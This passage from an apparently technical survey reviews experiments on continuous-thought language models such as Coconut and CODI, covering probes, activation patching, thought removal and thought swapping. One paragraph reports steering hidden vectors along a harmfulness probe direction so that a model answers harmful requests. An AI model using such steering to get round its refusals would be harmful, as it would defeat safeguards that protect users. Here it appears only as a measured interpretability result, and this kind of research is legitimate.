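| Written reasoning | none in training | full written solutions |
| Untuned GPT-2 | none in training | none |

The pause-token model is the most important control because it keeps Coconut's format and schedule but lacks the feedback. Its pause positions receive the same inputs for every problem, but the layers above attend to the question, so the hidden states there can still hold information about the problem for later positions to use. In the last two models, Aswal and colleagues forced thought positions into the input to take the same readouts.

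The mixed-stage model was meant as a perturbation of Coconut's training, but it may be closer than standard Coconut to the model Hao and colleagues probed. Their model was probably trained with the same mixing probability, 0.3.

### The search pattern on ProsQA

Hao and colleagues' probe measures the probability of each candidate node after the word "Every". Aswal and colleagues ran it on the whole ProsQA test set and recorded how often the most probable candidate was correct and how evenly the probability was spread across the candidates. They measured evenness as the entropy divided by $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates, so it runs from 0 to 1. If vector feedback produces a narrowing search, accuracy should rise and entropy should fall, more so in Coconut than in the pause-token model.

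| Thoughts | Correct (%), Coconut | Correct (%), pause tokens | Correct (%), mixed-stage | Entropy, Coconut | Entropy, pause tokens | Entropy, mixed-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The pause-token model shows the pattern at least as clearly as Coconut. The mixed-stage model, which does feed its vectors back, gets worse with depth. So the pattern doesn't require feedback, and feedback doesn't guarantee it. (Aswal and colleagues left out five and six thoughts because only 26 and 3 problems had enough nodes at those depths.)

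The early rows need some caution because, after one thought, the candidates' combined probability rounds to zero in both Coconut and the pause-token model. Coconut's entropy of 0.47 therefore describes how a tiny probability is divided among the candidates, while nearly all the probability goes to words that don't continue the path. In the mixed-stage model, the candidates' combined probability is 0.97.

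This suggests a mundane explanation for another part of the pattern. The probability on correct nodes may grow because the standard model forgot less about the later training stages. Each stage lasted five of the 50 passes over the data. The model was last trained to write after one thought 40 passes before training ended, and to write after four thoughts 25 passes before the end.

GPT-2 without fine-tuning also picked a correct candidate on 68.8 percent of problems after one forced thought. This is more often than Coconut, even though GPT-2 solves only 2.4 percent of ProsQA. Something in the wording of the questions must favor the correct nodes, perhaps the number of times a name appears. A score of 65 percent is therefore not evidence of planning.

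The mixed-stage result only partly contradicts the original claim. Hao and colleagues reported that the candidates narrowed between the first and second thoughts. The mixed-stage model's entropy does fall there, from 0.46 to 0.32, while standard Coconut's doesn't, and the reversal comes later. Aswal and colleagues didn't train the proper control for this model, which would be a pause-token model with the same mixing of stages.

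When the experiment was repeated on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the pause-token model again matched Coconut, but this time the mixed-stage model's entropy fell steadily, from 0.44 to 0.22. The reversal may therefore be specific to GPT-2, or even to one training run.

### Readable numbers in the controls

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens and counted how often the decoded words included an intermediate result from the gold trace. The table gives this hit rate in percent, with positions in order from the start of the latent reasoning.

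| Position | CODI | Coconut | Mixed-stage | Pause tokens | Written reasoning | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1 | 29.4 | 44.4 | 65.4 | 51.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 44.4 | 65.6 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 40.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 71.6 | 26.1 | 62.2 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 70.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 39.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 64.8 | 30.1 | 58.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 70.1 | 29.2 | 46.6 | 58.6 | 36.2 | 0.2 |

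CODI's alternation between numbers and apparent noise also appears in Coconut, shifted one position later, and more weakly in the written-reasoning model, which was never trained with thought vectors. So CODI's training method can't be the only cause. Aswal and colleagues don't settle on a cause, though the format of the training equations may be part of it. The pause-token model doesn't alternate, so the alternation may depend on feedback even though the readable numbers don't.

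The pause-token model had the highest hit rate over all positions, 62.1 percent compared with 41.5 percent for CODI. But it solved only 26.4 percent of the problems, while CODI solved 41.8 percent, so more readable intermediate results didn't make a model better at arithmetic.

Accuracy and hit rate were even less closely related on Llama. The mixed-stage model was the most accurate of the models with thoughts, at 51.7 percent, but its hit rate was only 9.0 percent. Untuned Llama solved just 7.7 percent of the problems, yet its hit rate was 30.7 percent, about the same as CODI's 30.2. So a hit rate near 30 percent in a Llama model is weak evidence that the model learned anything through latent training. CODI's strict alternation also disappeared on Llama.

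Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts follow the order of the solution by checking whether each position matches the step with the same number. For CODI, the match rate was 63.9 percent at position 1, 15.3 percent at position 3, 3.2 percent at position 5 and 0.2 percent at position 7. The rate also fell at later positions in every other model that had any matches, and they took this as evidence against an orderly scratchpad.

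But a scratchpad that holds results in order could also fail this test. On Walt's problem, CODI gave 24 at position 1 and 28 at position 3, in the right order, but the test requires the third result, 13, at position 3. Most school problems also have fewer than five steps, so position 5 usually has no fifth step to match. A fairer test would have checked whether each result first appears after the previous one.

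Finally, they looked for superposition in arithmetic by counting how often one position gave two or more different intermediate results. Pooled over positions, the rate was 10.7 percent for Coconut, 12.6 percent for CODI and 23.1 percent for the pause-token model, so this form of superposition was also most common in the model without vector feedback.

### Removing all the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues also removed all the thoughts at test time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

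| Base model | Method | ProsQA, with | ProsQA, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 | Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-2 | Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 79.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama | Coconut | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama | Mixed-stage Coconut | 99.8 | 99.8 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
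| Llama | Pause tokens | 99.8 | 99.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama | CODI | 99.8 | 99.8 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

The ProsQA columns confirm what Dilgren and Wiegreffe, as well as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, had found, that pretrained models rarely need their thoughts on this task. On arithmetic, nearly every model gets worse without them. The exception is the mixed-stage GPT-2, which oddly improves by more than eight points.

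The likely reason is that this model can still write out its reasoning, because its training kept returning to the stage with full written solutions. When it gets a question and no thoughts, it probably writes the steps instead. Its score of 39.1 percent is close to the written-reasoning model's 41.9 percent, and on Llama the scores are 49.4 and 53.3 percent. The same explanation fits the small drop on ProsQA, where GPT-2 makes many mistakes when it writes out the steps (the written-reasoning model scored 79.0 percent) and Llama makes few (96.8 percent). So for the mixed-stage models, the experiment probably compares thoughts with written steps rather than with no reasoning.

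Coconut's fall from 35.7 to 7.7 percent overstates how much its thoughts contribute. A GPT-2 that Hao and colleagues trained to answer immediately scored 16.5 percent, so part of the fall must come from putting the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The thoughts add about 19 points over that baseline.

Removing the pause tokens lowered Llama's score by 22.8 points, slightly more than removing Coconut's thoughts (21.2) or CODI's (21.1). The pause tokens carry nothing from one step to the next through the input. So a large drop after removal shows that a model depends on having those positions, but not that it depends on the vectors fed into them.

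### Restoring thoughts in a corrupted run

A model that can work without its thoughts might still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching with three runs. The clean run uses the original problem, and the corrupted run uses another problem with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the one from the clean run.

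They then compared the probabilities for the words of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as words that were likely in the clean run become unlikely. The score is

$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the words of the answer. IE stands for indirect effect. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means that it does nothing, and a negative score means that it makes the output worse.

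On ProsQA, Coconut's average divergence in the corrupted run was 15.3. Patching all the question positions lowered it to 1.6 (a score of 0.90), while patching all the thoughts lowered it only to 14.2 (a score of 0.07). If the model gets the question about Tom with the thoughts from a problem about Alex, it still answers about Tom.

Arithmetic was different. These scores follow from the average divergences for GPT-2:

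| Model | All question positions patched | All thoughts patched |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CODI | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Pause tokens | 0.54 | 0.43 |

With Coconut, the thoughts from the clean run move the output most of the way back to the original answer, even though the model is reading a different question. This is good evidence that the thoughts carry information about the problem and that the model uses it. Aswal and colleagues also describe the thoughts as the strongest site for CODI, but on these averages the question is stronger. The pause positions also score 0.43, so they hold problem-specific information even though their inputs are fixed.

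The mixed-stage model shows why this test is useful, because it performs better without thoughts, yet thoughts strongly affect its answer when they are present. Coconut on Llama shows nearly the opposite pattern. Removing its thoughts lowers performance by 21 points, but patching them gives a score of only about 0.20.

### Directions to which the loss is sensitive

A thought in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, but the model may respond to only a few combinations of them. To find those combinations, Aswal and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each thought, which gives the direction where a small change affects the loss most. For each latent step, they stacked the gradients from many problems into a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to find the smallest set of perpendicular directions that accounts for 95 percent of the gradients' total squared length.

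With these directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, they replaced each thought $h$ by

$$h + (\alpha - 1)BB^\top h$$

The product $BB^\top h$ is the part of the thought that lies along the sensitive directions. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes this part, $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. If the thought is (3, 4) and the only sensitive direction is (1, 0), then $\alpha = 0$ gives (0, 4) and $\alpha = 2$ gives (6, 4). The control applies the same scaling along an equal number of random directions.

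Removing the sensitive directions had clear effects on arithmetic. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Directions removed (average) | Unchanged | Without sensitive directions | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 127 | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 122 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| CODI | 36 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Pause tokens | 142 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

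Removing about a sixth of the directions hurts Coconut nearly as much as removing the thoughts altogether, and the random control rules out general disruption as the cause. The mixed-stage model falls to 9.9 percent, far below the 39.1 percent it reaches with no thoughts, apparently because it answers from its thoughts whenever it has them, even if they are damaged. Results were almost the same when Aswal and colleagues calculated the gradients from the model's own answer instead of the correct one.

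On Llama, the order of the two main methods reversed, and removing the sensitive directions hurt CODI more than Coconut. CODI's score fell from 44.4 to 11.3 percent, while Coconut's fell only from 33.2 to 31.3 percent. How much these directions matter therefore depends on the combination of base model and training method.

On ProsQA, Coconut still scored 98.0 percent after removal. Only amplification had an effect. It changed 0.2 percent of answers at $\alpha = 10$, 17.2 percent at 50 and 34.4 percent at 100, while amplifying random directions at 100 changed 1.2 percent. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't strictly bypass its thoughts and that their influence is graded.

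The difference from the random control is real, because the control added a much longer vector and still changed few answers. The sensitive part makes up only 2.6 percent of a ProsQA thought's length, while 12 random directions would contain about an eighth of that length on average.

This is less convincing as evidence of influence in ordinary use. At $\alpha = 100$, the amplified part is 2.6 times as long as the whole original thought, so the model receives an input it would never produce itself. Almost any input to a neural network has some effect if it is large enough, so the influence of nearly any input could be called "graded". Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range. The more useful result on ProsQA is that the thoughts have no measurable effect on accuracy at their normal strength. CODI's answers there barely changed even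 at $\alpha = 100$.

Thinking in terms of degree is more helpful for arithmetic, where a model may draw on both the question and its thoughts, and the balance differs between methods. Cywiński and colleagues' results from swapping single values in CODI are consistent with this.

Removing the mixed-stage GPT-2's thoughts lowered its ProsQA score by about four points, but Aswal and colleagues found no set of directions that accounted for the drop. They suggest that the signal is spread out. If the drop comes from switching to written steps, there may be no such signal.

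### How thoughts change from step to step

A breadth-first search has to change its frontier at every step. To see how much real thoughts change, Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each thought from the ones before it. They tried copying the previous thought, using a fitted linear map, and using a small neural network. The table shows $R^2$ for GPT-2. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the average thought scores 0, and a worse prediction scores below 0.

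| Model | ProsQA, copy | ProsQA, best fitted map | Arithmetic, copy | Arithmetic, best fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.99 | 0.65 | −0.66 | 0.43 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | −0.65 | 0.80 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.68 | 0.48 |
| Pause tokens | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

On ProsQA, each of Coconut's thoughts is almost a copy of the previous one. This fits Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' view that GPT-2 finds the answer while reading the question and then repeats it. It also casts doubt on the search probe, because the share of correct top candidates rose from 63.2 to 85.2 percent between two and three thoughts while the vectors hardly changed. The model may respond mainly to the number of thoughts before the closing marker. A small change in an important direction could also matter, and copying the previous thought predicted the next one less well within the sensitive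 directions, with an $R^2$ of 0.78.

The mixed-stage model's thoughts do change on ProsQA, but in nearly the same way for every problem. Aswal and colleagues found that the latent step alone accounted for 99.1 percent of the variation among thoughts, and the problem alone for 0.4 percent. Yet this model gave the candidates 0.97 of the probability after one thought. The simplest explanation is that its thoughts mostly encode how many steps are missing, and the model takes the candidates' names from the question when it starts to write. The remaining variation is small but could carry information about the graph.

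Arithmetic thoughts look more like a calculation. In Coconut and CODI, nearly half of the variation in these thoughts depended on the step and the problem together, as expected if each step holds a different result for each problem. Removing this part lowered accuracy the most, and keeping only this part lowered it only slightly.

Aswal and colleagues also compared the sensitive directions at neighboring steps, using a score that is 1 when the two sets span the same space and 0 when they are perpendicular. On ProsQA and arithmetic respectively, Coconut scored 0.97 and 0.51, and CODI scored 0.90 and 0.27. They concluded that influential thoughts change more from step to step, and in a more structured way.

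Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that this link between the thoughts' geometry and their influence didn't hold on Llama. Coconut's arithmetic thoughts were almost copies of each other, with an $R^2$ of 0.97, yet removing them lowered the score by 21 points. CODI's ProsQA thoughts changed a great deal, but the model didn't need them. So one can't infer that a model uses its thoughts from the fact that they change.

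### Could pause tokens search in parallel?

If a pattern is equally likely with and without vector feedback, it isn't evidence for or against the claim that feedback produces a search. Finding the same pattern in the pause-token model therefore doesn't refute the search account, because Coconut could search while the pause-token model produces the same probabilities in another way. The evidence against a search in GPT-2's thoughts comes from the removal results and from how little the vectors change.

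The pause-token model could also be searching. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens to perfectly solve some problems they can't solve without them. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains that extra positions let a transformer do more computation in parallel, whereas writing out steps lets it do more in sequence. Vector feedback also allows more sequential computation. Six latent steps in GPT-2 run its twelve layers six times in sequence, while six pause tokens pass through the layers only once, though that could still be enough for ProsQA.

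But the pause-token GPT-2 solved 95.6 percent of ProsQA with no pause tokens. If it searches, it can do so while reading the question, and the same is true of Coconut. The shared pattern may therefore mean that both models search or that neither does, but either way the accuracy doesn't depend on the fed-back vectors.

None of this applies directly to the two-layer model in *Reasoning by Superposition*, whose attention to the links is separate evidence that it searches. A pause-token version of that model would be a stricter test of what the feedback adds.

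The feedback does seem to help on arithmetic, since Coconut beat the pause-token model by nine points on GPT-2 and six on Llama. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports much larger gaps, with 76.1 against 33.7 percent on GSM8K and 46.6 against 14.6 percent on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. But that comparison lists pause tokens as a separate method, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

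Aswal and colleagues note that they studied only small models with six latent steps, and only after training. Because they trained a separate model for each task, some of the contrast between ProsQA and arithmetic may come from the training rather than the task. Their method also finds directions that affect the loss but doesn't identify what those directions mean, and several mechanisms could produce the same effects.

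The ProsQA results also depend on the training recipe. Cui and colleagues tried their reuse of earlier training stages on ProsQA and made a second change. In the early stages, they counted only the next step in the loss after the thoughts, instead of the whole remaining solution. When they added noise to the thoughts, accuracy fell to about 4 percent. As with the two-layer models, a score so far below 50 percent probably means that the model often named neither candidate. Still, this model clearly relies on its thoughts, so it is a better place to look for a parallel search than either of the Coconut models that Aswal and colleagues tested.

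## Which thoughts change the answer when altered

Removing all of a model's thoughts can show that it needs them, but not which ones matter or what information the model uses from them. Four studies altered thoughts more selectively and reached conflicting conclusions. Li and colleagues found that some latent steps affect the answer much more than others. Chang and colleagues reported that early thoughts have the most influence, and they raised accuracy slightly by editing thoughts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, concluded that Coconut's thoughts are mere placeholders. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, reached a similar conclusion about a model that plays chess.

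| Study | Base models | Tasks | Change to the thoughts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama3-1B, Qwen3-4B | arithmetic, everyday knowledge | set one of six to zero | written reasoning |
| Chang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | arithmetic, yes-or-no questions | remove, turn or transplant | unaltered run |
| Zhang and colleagues | four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | harmful requests, personality, exam questions | steer or swap all five | written reasoning |
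| Kshirsagar | Qwen3-14B | chess | replace, remove or zero all four | same model before reinforcement learning |

### Zeroing one thought at a time

Li and colleagues zeroed a single thought at a time in their Coconut and CODI models. On GSM8K, this changed 10 to 20 percent or more of the answers for several models, but on CommonsenseQA it mostly changed less than 10 percent. The most influential thought was often in the middle of the sequence. Answers generally changed more often in Coconut than in CODI, and less often with larger base models. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to the right one, so they measure how much a thought affects the answer, not whether it helps.

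To trace how influence spreads, Li and colleagues zeroed thought $t$ and made the model answer immediately after a later step $s$. They measured how far its predictions for the words of the correct answer had moved, averaged over problems:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } \text{KL}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t \text{ zeroed}}\right)$$

If each step used only the result of the one before, most of a step's influence would go to the next step. Written reasoning, split into up to six steps, came close to this, with at least 60 percent of the influence going to the next step. In the latent models, much more of the influence skipped the next step and went to later ones. In Coconut, an early step's strongest link was often to the last step.

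Such skips are to be expected in arithmetic. Carmen's 30 minutes of crosswords aren't used to calculate her 40 minutes of sudokus, and the model needs the 30 again only for the final sum. The measure may also exaggerate the skips, because it detects only changes in the final answer. If zeroing a thought corrupts the next intermediate result, the error may not show until the model uses that result.

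Li and colleagues also tested when the model settles on an answer, using yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset. They ran each question several times with random sampling and kept the questions that produced both answers. At each step they recorded the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so a 90-to-10 split scores 0.1 and an even split scores 0.5. When they scored the answers in the model's usual answer format, this number was low from the start. A separate probe of the thought vectors gave higher scores, which dropped only at the last step. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's output strongly favors one answer early, but its internal representation doesn't settle on one until late.

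But a probe that can't predict the final answer also produces an even split. The higher scores could therefore mean that the vectors contain little information about either answer, rather than support for both. Coconut and CODI also make no random choices during latent steps, so unless the experiment added randomness there, every run of a question had the same thoughts, regardless of its final answer.

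### Turning a thought toward another answer

Chang and colleagues removed thoughts from the end of the sequence and also tried small edits to the second thought, $z_2$. One edit turns it toward a target vector $t$, the last thought from the most similar training problem:

$$z_2' = \lVert z_2 \rVert \; \text{slerp}\left(\frac{z_2}{\lVert z_2 \rVert}, \frac{t}{\lVert t \rVert}; \alpha\right)$$

Slerp, or spherical interpolation, moves along the arc between two directions. At the chosen setting, $\alpha = 0.1$, the thought turns a tenth of the way, or 9 degrees if the two vectors are perpendicular. The other edit moves the thought in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer, with a step one-fifth of the thought's length.

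| Change | Answers changed (%) | Log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all six thoughts | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 | −0.12 |
| Turn the second toward the target | 21.5 | +0.85 |
| Move the second along the gradient | 24.1 | +1.02 |
| Insert another problem's thoughts | 2.5 | −0.05 |

The gradient edit makes the target answer nearly three times as likely, so editing an early thought can clearly steer the output. But the table gives little support to the claim that early thoughts matter most. Keeping the first thought prevents only 2 of the 10.7 points of change, close to the roughly 1.8 expected if all six thoughts mattered equally. Another of the group's methods, which edits the last two thoughts, raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points across the arithmetic tests, compared with 1.0 for either edit to the second thought.

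Oddly, a small change to one thought alters more than twice as many answers as removing all six. The gradient edit probably adds information that the thoughts don't normally carry. Neural networks are often sensitive to small input changes when the direction is chosen for maximum effect. Turning the thought by the same amount in a random direction would have been a useful control.

The gradient edit produced the largest gain in accuracy on Qwen3-8B with Coconut, raising it from 50.4 to 52.2 percent on GSM8K, or about 24 more problems out of 1,319. Gains on arithmetic ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. Chang and colleagues don't explain how the method finds the direction of the correct answer when the answer is unknown. They describe their tuning results as coming from a validation set, but the numbers are identical to their test results, so they may have chosen the settings on the test problems.

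Zhang and colleagues found Coconut's thoughts harder to steer than written reasoning steps. They trained linear probes to recognize a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, then made the smallest change to a hidden vector that sufficiently lowered the probe's score. GPT-4o judged whether the model's response changed as intended. In the harmfulness test, this meant answering a harmful request. On LLaMA 3 8B, steering succeeded in 50 percent of cases for written steps and 5 percent for thoughts. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.9 and 9.6 percent. In a second test, which tried to make the model sound happy, written steps were easier to steer in all four models.

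These results are compatible with Chang and colleagues', because the two groups steered in different directions. Chang and colleagues searched for any direction that would change the answer, while Zhang and colleagues used one that separates harmful from harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues had trained their models to produce thoughts only on PrOntoQA, the logic test with invented categories, which didn't require the thoughts to represent harmfulness. Steering the written steps also altered many more positions than steering the thoughts, since five sentences contain far more than five tokens.

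### Thoughts from the wrong problem

Swapping thoughts between problems is a fairer test because the model receives the kind of vectors it normally produces. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chemistry, distinguishes between a model that depends on the presence of thoughts and one that depends on their content. If only their presence matters, removing them hurts performance but swapping them doesn't. The thoughts then work like a *soft prompt*, a learned sequence of vectors that stays the same for every input.

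Zhang and colleagues swapped thoughts among 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and did the same with written steps. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Thoughts: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Written steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9, 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8, 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7, 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2, 25.3 | 73.1 |
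| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3, 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2, 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4, 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.9 |

(The 75.2 for LLaMA 2 may be a misprint, since it equals the score of the much newer Qwen model.)

Replacing the right thoughts with wrong ones changed up to 23 percent of the answers, so the thoughts did affect the output. But accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points, so the right thoughts helped little. This is weak evidence about Coconut in general, because the models had learned to use thoughts on logic puzzles, and exam questions mostly test knowledge.

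Chang and colleagues' transplant results support the same conclusion, although they interpret them differently. Replacing a problem's thoughts with those from another problem changed only 2.5 percent of answers, fewer than removing the thoughts did, while replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95.0 percent. They argue that thoughts transfer a reusable plan, because the output shifted toward the other problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases, compared with 30.0 percent for written reasoning. If this counts every case in which that answer became even slightly more likely, chance alone would give about half.

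*CALR* (2026) reports a similar result for a visual latent reasoning model, whose answers depended on the presence of thoughts but not on their problem-specific content. But Cywiński and colleagues showed, by swapping single values in CODI, that content does matter in small models trained on arithmetic.

### Training on shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages models to rely on superficial cues. They used Coconut to train LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU questions where option C was correct about 75 percent of the time, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were evenly distributed. About 70 percent of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30 percent after training on the original questions.

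Researchers added a long passage to each training question in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The passage was about the correct answer but didn't identify it as the answer. The model learned to name whatever the passage described. When tested, its accuracy was close to 100 percent with a passage about the right answer, 13 percent with no passage, and almost zero with a passage about a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60 percent in all three cases.

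These experiments show that Coconut doesn't protect a model from misleading training data, but not that it makes the problem worse, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a written-reasoning model on the same data. They blame the thoughts because errors caused by the passage rose from 20 percent after the first pass over the data, which used only written steps, to nearly 100 percent after the second, which introduced thoughts. But by then the model had also seen the misleading examples twice. Even a strong reliance on cues wouldn't show that the thoughts are unused, because a model could use them to carry out a shortcut.

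### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

Kshirsagar asked whether latent training helps because of what the thoughts contain or because it changes the weights in ways that help even without the thoughts. He first trained Qwen3-14B to write a five-part analysis of a chess position and then a move. Next, he used Coconut's schedule to replace the first two parts with four thoughts. Finally, he used reinforcement learning to reward good legal moves and penalize illegal ones. The share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 percent, but the model chose the best move only 9 or 10 percent of the time, about as often as a player picking legal moves at random.

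Kshirsagar ran the same six tests before and after reinforcement learning on 100 positions, and later repeated them on the final model with 1,000. The table shows the percentage of legal moves. (The final model scores 58 instead of 61 here because results varied slightly between runs.)

| Content of the four thought positions | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
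|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing, positions removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The final model plays more legal moves without its thoughts than the earlier model does with its own, so the improvement can't depend much on the thoughts. Replacing them with one average vector barely lowers performance, which suggests that their content doesn't matter either.

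The thoughts are also nearly the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Replacing them with their average vector removes the part that varies between boards, and the model plays just as well. The similarity alone wouldn't rule out useful content in the varying part, which can still be about 9 percent as long as the part the thoughts share.

Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption. When zeros replaced the thoughts, the final model kept 16 percent of its legal moves and the earlier model kept 2 percent. But the final model lost slightly more legal moves in total, 49 compared with 47. Kshirsagar reports both comparisons and prefers the percentages because the two models started with different numbers of legal moves.

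The design also limits the role of the thoughts. They replace the parts of the analysis about king safety and checks, but the model still writes three parts about captures, threats and improvements before it moves. This written text can supply any information missing from the thoughts. The result might be different if the model had to choose its move directly after the thoughts.

### Vectors outside the normal range

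The result can depend heavily on what replaces the thoughts. The model's performance collapsed with zeros, but it handled random vectors of normal length without trouble, even though neither contains any information about the board. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the processing itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even replacing part of one natural vector with part of another can produce a vector the model would not normally produce. Suppose all of a model's normal vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but the unusual vector may instead activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that normal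 inputs never use. The intervention may then produce the answer a researcher expects, but for a reason that doesn't apply in ordinary runs.

Measuring how unusual a vector is doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to be able to tell when an intervention had used one. In a test on choosing pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural vector was worse than chance at identifying those cases. Interventions optimized for a particular effect were especially likely to use the added pathways.

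An edit may change the answer by pushing later neurons outside their normal range. This makes Chang and colleagues' gradient edit harder to interpret than a simple swap, even though it hardly changes the vector's length. Liu and Chen propose limiting later neurons to the range of activity seen in normal runs and checking whether the effect survives. The check worked well unless the pathway activated by the edit kept every neuron within its usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, so the problem may be uncommon. None of the four studies of continuous thoughts ran this check.

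Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may push a model outside its normal range. For CODI on Llama, they also tried using average vectors and adding noise, and the pattern across steps stayed similar. They chose zeros partly because the same operation works for every base model, though the effect differs slightly between models. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each input, so a zeroed thought is no longer zero when it reaches the first layer. Llama and Qwen models encode position differently, so their first layer receives actual zeros.

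### Robustness and use

If adding noise to the thoughts doesn't change the answer, that doesn't prove the model ignores them. The model may have a spare copy of the information, as Liang and Pan found in CODI, or recalculate it from the question.

Fragility under noise is equally ambiguous. Cui and colleagues added noise vectors more than 100 times as long as the average thought vector. Coconut on Llama still solved about 20 percent of GSM8K, down from about 34 percent, while a model with written steps fell to nearly zero. They interpret Coconut's remaining accuracy as a sign of shortcuts. But in the written version, the noise affected only the last token before the answer. The model could still read the rest of the solution, so its collapse probably reflects disruption more than lost information.

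Kshirsagar compares his results with those of *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, which tested a mathematics model on problems it had solved using thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with zeros lowered accuracy from 100 to 33.3 percent, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0 points, and using random vectors of normal length lowered it by 9.5 points. As in Kshirsagar's chess model, zeros did the most damage and random vectors the least. Despite this similar pattern, the two studies reach opposite conclusions. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* concludes that the latent step is important, while Kshirsagar concludes that his model doesn't rely on the content of its thoughts.

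Both can be right about their own models, because random vectors barely hurt the chess model's performance. The 9.5-point loss is better evidence that content matters, though the choice of problems exaggerates the loss. When a test includes only problems that the model originally solved, any changed answer lowers accuracy, and there are no wrong answers that could be corrected by chance to offset the loss.

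The training method also affects how much a model relies on its thoughts. Cui and colleagues tested CoLaR, which trains each thought to match a compressed version of several written tokens. Without thoughts, CoLaR scored almost zero on GSM8K and about as well as guessing on ProsQA, while CODI on Llama still solved around 30 percent of GSM8K. CODI and Coconut don't give individual thoughts such a target, so their models are freer to find the answer without them.

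## Huginn, a model not trained to replace written steps with vectors

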